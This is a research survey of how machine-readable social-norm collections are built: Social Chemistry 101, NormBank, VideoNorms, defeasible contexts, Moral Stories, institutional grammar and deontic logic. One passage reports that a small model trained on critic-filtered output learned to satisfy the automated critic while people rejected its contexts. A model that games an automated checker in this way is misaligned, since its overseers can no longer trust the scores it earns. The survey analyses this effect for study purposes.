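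Three annotators who each agree or disagree with a proposed label always produce a majority, so at least two must have rejected the label for each of the 1,022 discarded norms that Liang and colleagues describe as ambiguous. The researchers could have considered the opposite label instead of dropping the norm. Many of the hard cases they inspected concern hospitality, respect for family or food, where a widely shared value takes a local form. The blender norm is similar, since consideration for sleeping neighbours is common but the hour at which people expect quiet varies. Removing such norms makes the test cleaner but makes norms look easier to sort than they are.

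Annotators can correct labels if they make their own judgments. For *NormViz*, Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2026) built pairs of pictures that differ in one culturally relevant detail, such as a gift plate in Japan with four fish or three. Three people from the country judged each picture as appropriate, inappropriate or neutral, and their majority could overrule the intended label. Only 38.6% of the material passed all the checks, but this rate reflects more than disagreement about norms, because a pair also failed if a picture didn't match its description.

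Filtering can also partly determine a test's result. *LoSoNA* (2026) uses 38 machine-written group chats to test whether a model picks up an unstated norm from what other participants do. It kept chats in which models tended to break the norm without examples to follow, and removed those in which models already complied. This is reasonable for a test of adaptation, but a high failure rate without examples is therefore little evidence of how often models break norms in ordinary chats.

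### Repeated norms and separate test data

About 260,000 of the 292,000 rules in Social Chemistry 101 are distinct sentences. The other 32,000 are repeats, so at least 228,000 of the distinct sentences (88%) occur only once. For most norms, the evidence is that one person wrote the sentence once. By contrast, the study of everyday norms by Strimling and colleagues used many people's ratings of the same behaviours in the same situations, which gives an average and a spread for each pairing. Social Chemistry 101 covers far more conduct but provides much less evidence about each norm.

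Some of this variety is only in the wording. A search for "smok" finds 451 rules, including "You should not smoke inside" and "It is bad to expose others to second hand smoke". These two could count as evidence for the same norm. "It's bad to smoke" is broader, since someone who smokes alone in a field breaks it but not the other two. Adding up the evidence requires deciding which differences matter, which can't be done by comparing spelling.

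Yerukola and colleagues used a program to merge equivalent norms from three older collections. It turned the main objects in each norm into numbers and grouped norms with similar values, which cut the set roughly in half. This is efficient, but objects are an imperfect guide to meaning. For example, a rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice and a rule against pointing with them both concern chopsticks but forbid different things. Liang and colleagues also merged equivalent norms and kept a list of every source for each one. Such a list can show how widely a norm appears, provided the sources didn't copy it from one another.

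Duplicates matter again when researchers divide a collection into training and test data. Forbes and colleagues used 80% of the situations for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing, with each source represented in proportion. No situation appeared in both the training and test data, but the same norm could. For example, one annotator might write "People should not steal from others" for a training situation about a friend, and another might write it for a test situation about a colleague.

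Whether overlap between training and test norms is a problem depends on the task. A model that has to find a suitable norm for a new event should be free to reuse an old one. If the aim is to test judgment of unfamiliar norms, the overlap can let a model score well by remembering norms it has already seen. A stricter split would first group norms by meaning, then put each group entirely in one part of the data.

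### Enlarging a collection by machine

A simple way to enlarge a collection is to vary examples that people have already checked. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) tests whether a model can use social norms to work out which object an ambiguous request refers to. The study started with 120 handwritten scenes, tested them on 210 participants and kept 51. It then used a procedure to turn these into 9,000 examples, about 176 per scene. The larger set can be used to test whether a model still answers correctly when details change, but it adds no new human evidence about the norms.

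In 2020, Forbes and colleagues trained language models from 2018 and 2019 to write norms for situations outside the collection, and called the result the Neural Norm Transformer. In the easier test, the model generated its own labels and a rule or an action to fit them. In the harder test, the researchers supplied the labels. For example, given a situation about making a smoothie early in the morning and the labels "bad", "legal" and "pressure against", the model might have to produce "running a blender at 5am".

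The models were good at producing relevant rules. In the harder test, human judges gave rules from the best model, T5, an average relevance score of 2.77 on a scale from 1 to 3. Rules picked at random from the collection scored 1.20, and rules copied from the most similar known situation scored 2.00. Much of this ability came from the models' earlier training on general text. Without that training, another model, GPT-2 XL, scored 1.35 instead of 2.65.

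The models were much worse at following labels. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and for a label with one possible answer the score was the share of matches. The best model reached 0.51 for how good or bad the action is, 0.42 for cultural pressure and 0.28 for whether the person is doing it. These scores are low, though clearly above those of random entries. The best models scored 0.74 on legality, but so did random entries, presumably because most everyday actions are legal. For the share of people who would accept the rule, no trained model beat random choice.

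A user of the Neural Norm Transformer could therefore expect a norm on the right subject, but couldn't rely on it to have the requested strength or popularity. These models are several generations old, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

### Models draft and people correct

Researchers now often have a model draft the norms and people correct them. *VideoNorms* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this for 15-second clips from four American and four Chinese television shows. In a pilot, annotators wrote norms from scratch, but this was slow and tiring, and a clip could suggest so many norms that people rarely chose the same one. In the main study, Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro drafted 511 entries for the American shows and 500 for the Chinese ones. Each draft included a norm, whether the characters followed or broke it, and the words and gestures that showed this.

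Three annotators from the relevant country then reviewed every entry separately. They could edit any field, and had to confirm their agreement if they changed nothing. The researchers calculated the correction rate for each show as follows:

```
correction rate = fields edited by all annotators / fields reviewed by all annotators
```

The edit rate ranged from 18% to 26% for the American shows and from 42% to 53% for the Chinese ones. If one of the three annotators edits a field, that field adds one edit out of a possible three. A small change of wording counts as much as a reversed verdict, so the rate doesn't measure the share of norms that were wrong.

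The rates for individual fields are more informative.

| Field | Edited, US shows | Edited, Chinese shows |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and relationships | 5% | 57% |
| Category of norm | 15% | 51% |
| Whom the norm applies to | 29% | 54% |
| The norm itself | 17% | 58% |
| Followed or broken | 14% | 26% |
| Evidence in speech | 23% | 65% |
| Evidence in gesture and expression | 20% | 54% |

Annotators also corrected the events' start and end times, but much less often. If all nine fields count equally, the American average is about 14%, which is below the rate for every American show. The two sets of figures therefore don't seem to cover the same fields, and small differences between shows deserve little weight.

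Varimalla and colleagues conclude that fully automatic norm collection is risky for cultures with less training data. The contrast between the countries is large enough to support the warning, but the model's knowledge of Chinese norms may not be the only cause. The Chinese annotators also agreed less with one another. All three gave matching answers on 14% of entries, compared with 54% in the American group, and all three differed on 41%, compared with 8%. With only three people per country, some of the gap could come from how freely each person edited. The gap is especially large in the description of the setting, which requires less knowledge of norms than the other fields.

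Agreement on whether characters followed a norm was higher, though the researchers measured it only where annotators had already agreed on the norm. The result also depends on the version of kappa. In the final Chinese benchmark, 83% of entries show a norm being followed. If two annotators used the labels in that proportion and agreed on 90% of entries, a version of kappa that accounts for the imbalance would give about 0.65, while one that treats both labels as equally likely would give 0.80. Varimalla and colleagues prefer the second version because the first can make good agreement look poor on unbalanced data.

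For their benchmark, they kept entries on which all three annotators agreed. They sent entries with a two-to-one split to two more annotators and kept those on which four of the five agreed. This left 542 of the 1,011 entries. The researchers planned to release all the annotations for people who want to study the disagreements.

Correcting drafts has two weaknesses that don't show up in the correction rate. Annotators may accept a plausible draft that they would never have written, and they can't correct a norm the model didn't propose. The high number of edits shows that they didn't approve everything. Still, Varimalla and colleagues acknowledge that the drafts may have influenced the annotators, and say that they aimed for correct norms rather than a complete list.

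### Making a model fill in a schema

A schema is a fixed set of fields that every entry must have. Kong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search*, tested whether one helps a model write rules for institutions, such as a restaurant that wants its staff to check in and out of shifts. Their schema has five parts: who and where, what triggers the rule, what it requires or forbids, what counts as evidence, and a procedure for exceptions, enforcement and appeals. The model had to fill every part. In this format, the blender norm would become something like this:

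```
scope:      residents; kitchens
trigger:    5am
norm:       prohibition; forbidden action: running a blender
evidence:   noise log
procedure:  exception: written consent from neighbours
            enforcement: warning from the building manager
            appeal: residents' committee
```

The original sentence supports only the action and the hour. The rest is invention, and the word "rude" has disappeared.

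Kong and colleagues compared this schema with simply asking for a rule in prose. They also built a system that collects possible entries for each part of the schema from templates, the institution's records and a language model. The system repeatedly makes small changes to a combination of these entries, favouring changes that fit the records, then writes the result as prose and polishes it. In the main test, GPT-4o-mini did the writing and GPT-5.1 scored the results.

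| Measure, in % | Ordinary prompt | Schema alone | Schema with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 60.4 | 72.7 | 80.2 |
| Possible to carry out | 61.7 | 53.8 | 73.3 |
| Fluent | 83.1 | 54.1 | 92.5 |
| Readable | 79.8 | 47.7 | 79.5 |
| Faithful to the goal | 59.2 | 68.4 | 79.2 |
| Average | 68.8 | 59.3 | 81.0 |
| Passes a strict check against records | 0.0 | 4.2 | 51.1 |

The schema alone made the rules more specific and more faithful to the goal, but worse overall. A model can fill the evidence field with a noise log even if nobody keeps one. The search addressed this by favouring evidence that the institution records. However, of the five qualities that GPT-5.1 scored, fluency and readability improved most over the schema alone, so the polishing probably explains part of the higher average. Human raters who didn't know which method had produced each rule also preferred the search system.

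The advantage also depends on the model. When GPT-5.1 wrote the rules, the ordinary prompt scored 84.1 for average quality and the search system 81.5, but the rules from the ordinary prompt still failed the strict check every time. This failure matters a good deal for a workplace policy that someone has to enforce, and less for everyday norms, which people follow without logs or appeals. None of these results shows that a schema would improve a collection of everyday norms.

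A fixed schema also can't represent kinds of norm that its designers left out. The one used by Kong and colleagues allows only an obligation, a prohibition or a mixture of the two. It has no category for "It is OK to want to take revenge", which is a permission, or for "It's good to care for the elderly", which praises an action without requiring it. A model that must choose from these categories will turn the second into a duty. *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026), which deals with legal texts, uses a broader schema that includes permissions, rights and an "other" category, but it has no separate types for rudeness and kindness.

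Compulsory fields cause a different problem. If a norm has no known exceptions, or nobody has considered them, a blank exceptions field would be accurate. A model that must fill the field will supply an exception anyway, and readers can't tell it from one that people actually recognise.

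## Adding context, intentions and consequences

"It is rude to run a blender at 5am" is a defeasible norm, meaning that it holds by default but added facts can overturn it, for example if the person lives alone on a farm or is making a liquid meal for a sick child. In a rule of thumb, those facts can only go in the wording of the action. Other formats record them as conditions that a program can check, as free text with a reason attached, or as a short story.

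### NormBank: conditions from a menu

*NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) represents each norm as a setting, a behavior, a list of constraints and one of three labels (expected, okay or unexpected). The format draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's comparison of social life to a play in which people perform roles on a set. The constraints therefore cover a person's role, attributes such as age or religion, whatever else the person is doing, and the environment, including the time of day, noise level and country. Constraints can also describe other people in the scene.

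The paper's opening example is drinking coffee, which suits a customer in a café but not a barista at work there. In simplified form, the entries would look like this:

```
setting:     cafe
behavior:    drink hot coffee

expected     when  PERSON's role is 'customer'
unexpected   when  PERSON's role is 'barista'
                   AND PERSON's behavior is 'working'
```

Coffee is also unexpected for a young student in a classroom, which needs an entry of its own because the setting is different.

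Annotators use "and" for constraints that must all hold, and "or" for alternatives. The two are easy to confuse, so the qualifying quiz includes a question about eating shrimp in a restaurant. Eating shrimp is unexpected if the customer is vegan *or* follows Jewish dietary law, and okay if the customer is not vegan *and* does not follow that law. Using "and" in the first case would wrongly limit the judgment to customers who are both vegan and follow Jewish dietary law.

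A verdict for two constraints together doesn't always follow from the verdicts for each alone. Ziems and colleagues point out that a waiter may drink soda, and that people may usually drink soda while working, but that a waiter may not drink soda while working. The blender norm needs combinations too:

```
setting:     home
behavior:    run a blender

unexpected   when  time of day is 'early morning'
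                   AND OTHER's role is 'neighbor'
                   AND OTHER's behavior is 'sleeping'
okay         when  population density is 'rural'
                   AND PERSON's behavior is 'living alone'
expected     when  PERSON's role is 'parent'
                   AND OTHER's medical condition is 'needs liquid food'
             OR    PERSON's behavior is 'making a smoothie'
                   AND time of day is 'afternoon'
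```

The norm now includes the sleeping neighbour, so "5am" no longer has to stand in for "while people nearby are asleep". The farmer is covered as well. But the word "rude" is gone, as is any indication of why sleep matters. A parent who makes the liquid meal at 5am beside a sleeping neighbour also matches two entries with opposite labels, and NormBank, unlike formal logics of exceptions, has no rule for choosing between them.

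### Why annotators started from the behavior

Earlier collections were mostly built by showing people a situation and asking which norms it brought to mind. Ziems and colleagues instead gave annotators a setting and a behavior, and asked under what circumstances the behavior would be expected, okay or unexpected.

One reason was to collect unusual contexts. People who have to say when yelling is fine may think of a roller coaster, while reading about a quarrel would only remind them of the ordinary rule against yelling. The other reason was to keep models from learning a shortcut in training. If every example of yelling in a collection is bad, a model can learn to label yelling as bad whatever the circumstances. Including examples of the same behavior with opposite labels makes that shortcut fail. Ziems and colleagues found likely effects of the shortcut in Delphi, a 2021 model that judged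 short descriptions of conduct. Delphi judged breathing heavily and asking someone about their sex life negatively, even when the first was done by a runner on a track and the second by a doctor at a checkup.

GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, generated the behaviors. The researchers asked it for unexpected behaviors as well as expected ones, since it would otherwise have listed mostly typical conduct. It also proposed the roles, about five or six for each of 129 settings. Annotators could choose constraints from menus or type their own, and they earned a bonus for each constraint they added. They produced 155,423 norms with an average of 2.63 constraints each. Annotators took the exact value from a menu for 69% of constraints. The menus were least useful for describing what else a person is doing, where annotators typed their own answer 59% of the time.

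### "Expected" as duty and as prediction

As in some rules of thumb, "expected" can express a duty or a prediction. NormBank defines a behavior as expected if duty requires it or if people anticipate it with high probability. The blender entries above include both kinds, since feeding a sick child is a duty, while using a blender for an afternoon smoothie is only likely. "Unexpected" similarly covers what is forbidden or taboo and what hardly ever happens. In one published entry, the label applies to a barista who talks about sex at work, and in another it applies to growing tomatoes in a freezing garden without a greenhouse, which nobody disapproves of.

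The labels therefore merge injunctive norms (what people should do) with descriptive ones (what people usually do). Ziems and colleagues chose the language of expectation because they wanted to describe observable social life without ruling on what people ought to do. That is a good reason to avoid "moral" and "immoral", but they could still have labelled duty and frequency separately. A household robot that treated "expected" as "required" would classify mashing the fruit by hand as a violation.

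The word also means something different here than in Social Chemistry 101, where "expected" and "OK" share one value on the judgment scale. In NormBank they exclude each other, and saying that a behavior can be both under the same constraints is a wrong answer on the quiz. Anyone who combines the two collections has to convert the labels first.

### Only 55% of sampled situations correct

To check NormBank, Ziems and colleagues had other people judge its entries for 300 pairs of setting and behavior. These people also judged constraints that language models had written for given labels. BART, a 2019 model, had been trained on NormBank, while a 2022 version of GPT-3 was given only seven examples.

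| Who wrote the constraints | Label correct | Constraints can all be true together | Constraints per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormBank's annotators | 55% | 82.5% | 2.68 |
| BART, with random sampling | 46% | 100% | 1.62 |
| GPT-3 | 61% | 95% | 2.34 |

The models are now of historical interest, but the figure for the human entries still matters to anyone who uses the collection. Ziems and colleagues write that a majority can agree on the right answer for the collection's norms, yet the evaluators, by majority vote, confirmed only about half of the sample.

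They attribute the disagreement to differences in what people know. For example, one annotator recorded that Cambodians honour their ancestors at Cambodian New Year, and another, apparently unfamiliar with the custom, marked this as unexpected. Unusual contexts will produce such disputes, and GPT-3 may have scored higher partly because its contexts were more typical. Ignorance of customs can't explain the second column, where more than a sixth of the sampled human entries had constraints that could not all hold at once. Some annotators may have confused "and" with "or", and the bonus for extra constraints may have encouraged them to add one that conflicted with the others.

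### 157 million triples

NormBank's menus contain 404 constraints on the environment and 578 on personal attributes, or 982 in total. Since a typical norm has two or three constraints, the number of possible triples gives an idea of how many contexts a single behavior could have:

```
(982 × 981 × 980) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 157,345,860
```

That is about a thousand triples for every norm in the collection, for just one behavior in one setting. NormBank has 129 settings with an average of about 113 candidate behaviors each, so the total is over two trillion triples.

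Many of these triples are impossible or irrelevant. The environmental menu includes 195 countries, and about 16 million triples put the scene in two of them at once. Others are irrelevant to the behavior, such as being blonde during the festival of Holi in the blender example. But the count omits roles, other behaviors and everything that annotators typed themselves. NormBank has about 63,000 distinct constraints, which would make about 42 trillion triples. The soda example shows why testing constraints one at a time isn't enough, but whether anyone could list all the relevant contexts is as much a philosophical question as an arithmetical one.

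A model has to generalize from the contexts it has seen. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, learned to predict NormBank's labels with 75% accuracy for pairs of setting and behavior that were not in its training data. Training on NormBank first also raised its accuracy from 64.3% to 71.1% on a separate test that required choosing between two actions on moral grounds. But training first on Social IQa instead, a set of questions about people's motives and reactions, raised it to 70.9%. The improvement may therefore come from practice with social situations in general rather than from NormBank's constraints.

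### Free-text contexts with reasons

Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, object that fixed categories such as role and setting break a situation into fragments. Their collection, the defeasible rules of thumb, takes actions from Social Chemistry 101 and adds contexts in ordinary sentences. Some contexts make the action more acceptable and some make it less so, and each comes with a reason. Setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue, and less acceptable in a field of dry grass, because the fire is likely to get out of control. In this format, the blender norm might become:

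```
action:            running a blender at 5am
judgment:          it's rude

more acceptable:   your child is ill and can only swallow liquids
reason:            feeding the child matters more than a minute of noise

less acceptable:   your neighbour has just come home from a night shift
reason:            it costs someone the only sleep they will get today
```

Rao and colleagues call the first kind of context "strengthening" because it makes the action more acceptable, and the second "weakening" because it makes the action less acceptable. A strengthening context therefore weakens the rule that the action is rude.

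The reasons are the main advance on the formats described so far because they let a reader extend the norm to cases that nobody listed. If the reason is lost sleep, running a vacuum cleaner at 5am is probably rude too. Free text can also easily include motives. For example, Rao and colleagues give revenge as a context that makes setting a fire worse.

Unlike NormBank, the format doesn't give a verdict for each context. It records only the direction in which a context shifts the judgment, and an action can become more acceptable while remaining rude. One entry marks flaking out on someone as more acceptable if that person has been behaving destructively, but it doesn't specify whether flaking out is then fine or just less rude. In the researchers' check, people rated about a fifth of the valid contexts as changing the judgment only slightly.

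### How a small model wrote 578,000 contexts

People did not write these contexts. Rao and colleagues used language models from 2022 and 2023 in a cycle of writing, filtering and retraining:

1. GPT-3 wrote contexts and reasons in both directions for 60,000 actions, 212,000 in total.
2. A second model, called the critic, removed the entries it scored as poor, which left 85,000. It had learned from people's ratings of contexts by GPT-3.
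3. The researchers trained Flan-T5, a model about one sixtieth the size of GPT-3, on the remaining entries.
4. Flan-T5 then wrote ten contexts in each direction for new actions. The critic filtered these, and another program removed repeats by comparing contexts in pairs and keeping only one whenever each implied the other. The researchers retrained Flan-T5 on what was left.
5. They repeated the fourth step once, used the improved model on another 94,000 actions, and combined the results with the earlier sets. For this final collection they raised the critic's passing score from 0.8 to 0.96.

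The collection has 115,000 actions, about five contexts for each, and as many reasons as contexts. Training on several contexts per action helped the model produce more varied contexts. When the researchers trained the model from the second retraining on only one context for each action and direction, ten attempts produced about two distinct valid contexts, compared with about five when they trained it on several.

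People judged 85.9% of a sample of contexts valid, meaning that the context changed the action's acceptability in the intended direction. They judged 98.5% of the reasons valid, but this figure may leave out reasons attached to bad contexts. When Rao and colleagues collected ratings for the critic, raters assessed a reason only if they had accepted its context, and the final check may have worked the same way. All three raters gave the same answer about a context in only 57% of cases.

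The critic is a weaker substitute for human judgment than its role in the process suggests. The next table compares its scores with people's ratings of each model's single best context. This output was unfiltered, which is why even the final model's rating is below 85.9%.

| Model | Valid, according to the critic | Valid, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 53% | 56% |
| Flan-T5, first training | 68% | 54% |
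| After one retraining | 75% | 60% |
| After two retrainings | 79% | 62% |
| Final model | 86% | 71% |

The critic accepted slightly fewer of GPT-3's contexts than people did. After Flan-T5 was trained on text the critic had accepted, the critic's acceptance rates for its output were 14 to 17 points higher than people's. Flan-T5 had apparently learned to produce what the critic accepts, including contexts that people reject. It still improved by human standards, from 54% to 71%. But the paper used only the critic to compare it with GPT-4, so the small model's lead of 86% to 77% isn't good evidence that it was better.

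Rao and colleagues also describe typical mistakes. Some contexts are irrelevant, such as staying up all night "while in a relationship". Others are far-fetched, such as a chess team made up of people convicted of serious crimes, and some shift the judgment in the wrong direction. Contexts can also reflect stereotypes. When prompted for something that would make a lack of free speech worse in a given country, the final model produced "in a workplace setting" for the United States, Britain and Japan, but a history of human rights abuses for Thailand, Korea and Russia.

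For every action, the process also requires both contexts that make the action more acceptable and contexts that make it less acceptable. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps nothing justifies an act such as genocide, but they set such cases aside because the actions they study come from everyday life. Even for everyday actions, the process can produce excuses that people would reject, as can a format with a compulsory exceptions field.

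### Moral Stories: one aim, two ways to achieve it

Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Stories*, put the norm inside a narrative of seven sentences. Annotators received three rules of thumb from Social Chemistry 101, chose one and wrote a story around it. The blender norm could produce this one:

| Part | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Norm | It is rude to run a blender at 5am. |
| Situation | Dana starts work at six and shares a thin kitchen wall with a neighbour. |
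| Intention | Dana wants a smoothie for breakfast. |
| Moral action | Dana makes the smoothie the night before and puts it in the fridge. |
| Moral consequence | The neighbour sleeps until the alarm goes off. |
| Immoral action | Dana gets up at five and runs the blender. |
| Immoral consequence | The neighbour wakes up and can't get back to sleep. |

The story states the harm to the neighbour, which Social Chemistry 101 leaves implicit, and includes an acceptable alternative. Both actions must be plausible ways of fulfilling the same intention, and the instructions require that intention to be reasonable, so it never explains why one action is moral and the other is not. Moral Stories can't show the difference between running a blender to feed a child and running it to annoy the neighbour.

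"Moral" here means consistent with the chosen norm, and some stories use the word more broadly than usual. In one, James wants to eat at his desk in an open-plan office, and the norm is to be respectful of others at work. Buying a salad counts as moral and buying a curry as immoral, because the smell of the curry bothers his colleagues.

Emelin and colleagues told annotators to avoid loaded words such as "steal" and "assaulted" when describing actions, so that a model couldn't rely on them. They collected about 14,000 stories and kept 12,000 after a check.

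### Why the classifier reached 99%

The researchers then trained RoBERTa to classify actions as moral or immoral, giving it more of the story each time. Each story has one moral and one immoral action, so guessing would score 50%. They tested the model separately on norms unlike those in its training data, on actions without words that are common in only one kind of action, and on pairs of actions with nearly the same wording.

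| What the model saw | Unfamiliar norms | No telltale words | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 84% | 79% | 80% |
| Plus the norm | 92% | 88% | 87% |
| Plus situation and intention | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| Plus consequence | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The first row shows that most of these actions are recognisable without any context. Adding the norm cut errors on unfamiliar norms from 16% to 8%. Adding the situation and intention gained only one more point there, but three or four on the harder tests. Context therefore helped most when the wording of the action revealed less.

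Emelin and colleagues offer a simpler explanation than moral judgment for the near-perfect performance in the last row. Annotators usually gave moral actions happy consequences and immoral actions unhappy ones, so the model could answer by checking whether the story ended well. Given only the action and its consequence, without the norm or the situation, it still scored 98% to 99%.

Emelin and colleagues argue that good actions mostly turn out well in real life. Perhaps they do, but a person deciding whether to run a blender doesn't yet know what will happen. Some stories also break the pattern. In one, a police interrogator treats a terror suspect with respect, and the suspect refuses to talk. When the interrogator has him waterboarded instead, the suspect agrees to tell him anything, though the interrogator can't know whether the information is reliable. A model that judged actions only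 by whether they succeed could easily get this story wrong.

The researchers also had models write parts of the stories. Given a norm, a situation and an intention, BART wrote an action that followed or broke the norm as requested 66% of the time. In one failure, from a story about keeping a dog on a leash, it had the owner take the dog for long walks but left out the leash. When the model wrote ten actions and a classifier chose the best, the figure rose to 83%. Predicting the consequences of the chosen action and rewriting the action in light of them raised it to 89%. Anticipating consequences helped, but most of the improvement came from choosing among ten attempts. These results are from 2020 and don't show what current models can do.

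### Edits of a few words

A contrast set is a group of test items made by small edits to existing items that change the correct answer. A model that answers the original based on its meaning should change its answer too. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, edited items from the first 333 rows of Moral Stories and gave them to a RoBERTa classifier that took the norm, situation, intention, action and consequence as input. The classifier's accuracy on unedited stories is 99.8% in the paper's abstract and 99.55% in its results table.

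| Edit | Items | Should the answer change? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names or genders swapped | 324 | No | 100% |
| Norm replaced | 333 | No | 98% |
| Verdict stated in the action | 227 | No | 77% |
| Verdict implied in the action | 101 | No | 59% |
| Facts changed | 188 | Yes | 52% |

Only the last row is a contrast set in the strict sense. The classifier's accuracy on it was 51.58%, about what guessing would give. A classifier that ignored the edits and repeated its old answers would have scored close to zero, so this one changed its answer about half the time. It scored highest (71%) when the setting changed and lowest (26%, or 6 of 23 items) when an object changed. In one of the object edits, a child gives her classmates candy cigarettes instead of real ones, so the norm against pressuring people to smoke no longer applies, although the sentence is almost the same.

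These figures need some caution because the paper began as Fitzgerald's four-week project for a course on AI alignment, and it reports no check of the new labels by other people. Some of the labels are debatable. In one story, George irresponsibly calls an ambulance for a tiny cut from a nail. Fitzgerald makes the nail rusty and relabels the call as moral, but a rusty nail is a reason to see a doctor about tetanus, hardly a reason to call an ambulance. The story still ends with an annoyed ambulance crew and an embarrassed George. A classifier that relies on the ending will label the action immoral, and a thoughtful person might agree.

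Fitzgerald replaced norms such as "It's rude to wake people up" with ones such as "It's rude to let people sleep in too late", but still counted the original answers as correct. The classifier gave those answers 98% of the time. Fitzgerald suggests that it had learned the norms in training and no longer needed them in the input, much as adults don't need to be told that stealing is wrong. The earlier experiments point to another explanation. If the consequence is enough for 98% or 99% accuracy, the classifier had little need to use the norm at all. Whether it used the norm matters because Moral Stories defines a moral action as one that observes the stated norm, so reversing the norm should arguably reverse some of the answers.

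Changing the tone had a larger effect. Accuracy fell to 77% when the text stated the wrong verdict outright, as in "Alan displays moral behavior by coercing his classmates" into giving to charity. It fell further when the wording only implied a verdict. But some of those edits also change what happened, as when a man who puts out a hand for a cat to sniff now does so "threateningly". Fitzgerald acknowledges that such wording can suggest a different event.

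Fitzgerald concludes that models need norms written as tables of conditions, like NormBank's, instead of single sentences. The experiment doesn't test this, because the classifier was never trained on such tables. A table would also help only if it included the relevant condition, and NormBank's menus of roles, ages and times of day don't include whether a cigarette is made of candy.

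## Norms in logical form and how conflicts are resolved

When two NormBank entries give opposite labels to the same act, a program choosing between them must compare the norms and work out whether one is an exception to the other. Political scientists, logicians and AI researchers have designed formats that allow this comparison. These formats are stricter than a sentence or a menu of conditions, so the writer must settle questions that an English sentence leaves open.

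### A grammar with five slots

Crawford and Ostrom's *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995) proposes a grammar for the rules, norms and shared strategies that guide people in groups. Watkins and Westphal's *People Don't Talk in Institutional Statements* (2015) explains its five parts: whom the statement applies to, a deontic word such as "must" or "may", an action or outcome, the conditions, and an "or else".

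The type of statement depends on which parts it has. A rule has all five. For example, villagers must not let their animals trample the irrigation channels, or else they pay a fine. A norm has no "or else". Ostrom's example is that people who use the microwave must clean up their own mess. A strategy has neither an "or else" nor a deontic word. For example, when a phone call drops, the person who placed it calls back. "Norm" is narrower here than in most of the AI literature, where the irrigation rule would also be a norm.

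The blender sentence fills only two of the five slots.

| Part | In the sentence | One way to complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Not stated | Anyone with neighbours in earshot |
| Deontic word | Not stated, though "rude" suggests one | Should not |
| Action | Running a blender | Running a blender |
| Conditions | 5am | 5am, while someone nearby is asleep |
| Or else | Not stated | None |

The statement is a norm when completed this way. It would become a rule if the lease set a fine for kitchen noise. A neighbour's anger would not make it a rule, because Ostrom reserves "or else" for penalties that a group has agreed on and has some way of monitoring. If residents all wait until eight without thinking they have to, they share a strategy.

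A statement with no conditions applies by default at all times and in all places. "It is wrong to lie" then becomes a ban on every lie, which is more than most people mean when they say it.

Watkins and Westphal tried the grammar on ordinary speech, in 80 interviews with people who restore oak woodland around Chicago. They first tried to mark statements sentence by sentence, but this failed because people told anecdotes about how things get done, and the parts of a single statement could be scattered over several interviews. The researchers had to assemble the statements by hand, and filled an empty slot only when something in the interviews supported it. In an early check, two researchers working separately agreed on 80% of the statements.

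Even careful coders can misclassify a word as deontic. One of their statements is that volunteers may receive rewarding social relationships if they spend enough time volunteering, with "may" in the deontic slot. The word expresses a possibility here, but a program that relied on the slot would record a permission.

### Standard deontic logic

Logicians replace the deontic word with an operator. In standard deontic logic, O*p* means that *p* is obligatory, P*p* that it is permitted and F*p* that it is forbidden. If *b* stands for "you run the blender at 5am", the blender norm is F*b*, which is short for O¬*b*. The formula doesn't represent "rude" or who "you" refers to.

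Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, list the principles of the system:

- Every truth of ordinary propositional logic holds.
- O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is obligatory, so is its "then" part.
- Anything provable is obligatory.

People often picture this by imagining all the worlds in which everyone does everything they should. O*p* is true if *p* holds in all these ideal worlds, and P*p* is true if *p* holds in at least one. This works well until somebody does something wrong, because the ideal worlds contain no wrongdoing and so don't show what someone should do afterwards.

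### Chisholm's puzzle

Many everyday norms apply only after someone has broken another norm. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty obligations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* (2022) gives the example "If you have hurt your friend, you should apologise to her". Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic cannot represent such obligations properly, and the blender example reproduces his puzzle. Let *a* stand for "you apologize to the neighbour".

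```
1. You ought not run the blender.                  O¬b
2. If you don't run it, you ought not apologize.   O(¬b → ¬a)
3. If you do run it, you ought to apologize.       b → Oa
4. You run it.                                     b
```

These four statements fit together perfectly well in ordinary life. An apology for a noise nobody made would only confuse the neighbour, and an apology for a real one is the least you can do. But the logic derives a contradiction from them:

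```
5. O¬b → O¬a    from 2, by the principle for conditionals
6. O¬a          from 1 and 5
7. Oa           from 3 and 4
8. ¬O¬a         from 7, as nothing is both obligatory and forbidden
```

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other, though the derivation uses two kinds of inference that are each plausible. Deontic detachment derives a duty from an existing one, as in "you ought not run the blender, so you ought not apologize." Factual detachment derives a duty from a fact, as in "you ran the blender, so you ought to apologize."

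In the derivation, O applies to the whole of one conditional but only to the "then" part of the other. Giving them the same form removes the contradiction but makes one of them redundant, because it then follows from another premise. If the duty to apologize becomes O(*b* → *a*), it follows from O¬*b*, because the blender is off in every ideal world and a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. By the same reasoning, you ought to play the drums if you run the blender. If the duty not to apologize instead becomes ¬*b* → O¬*a*, it follows just from the fact that you ran the blender, which makes its "if" part false.

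The main repair is to treat conditional obligation as basic, instead of building it from O and an ordinary "if". O(*a* | *b*) means that *a* is obligatory given *b*, which is true when *a* holds in the best of the worlds where *b* holds. In the best worlds overall, nobody runs the blender or apologizes, but in the best worlds where you do run it, you apologize. These claims are about different sets of worlds, so they cannot conflict. Van der Torre and Tan, among others, analyse contrary-to-duty obligations with conditional operators of this kind.

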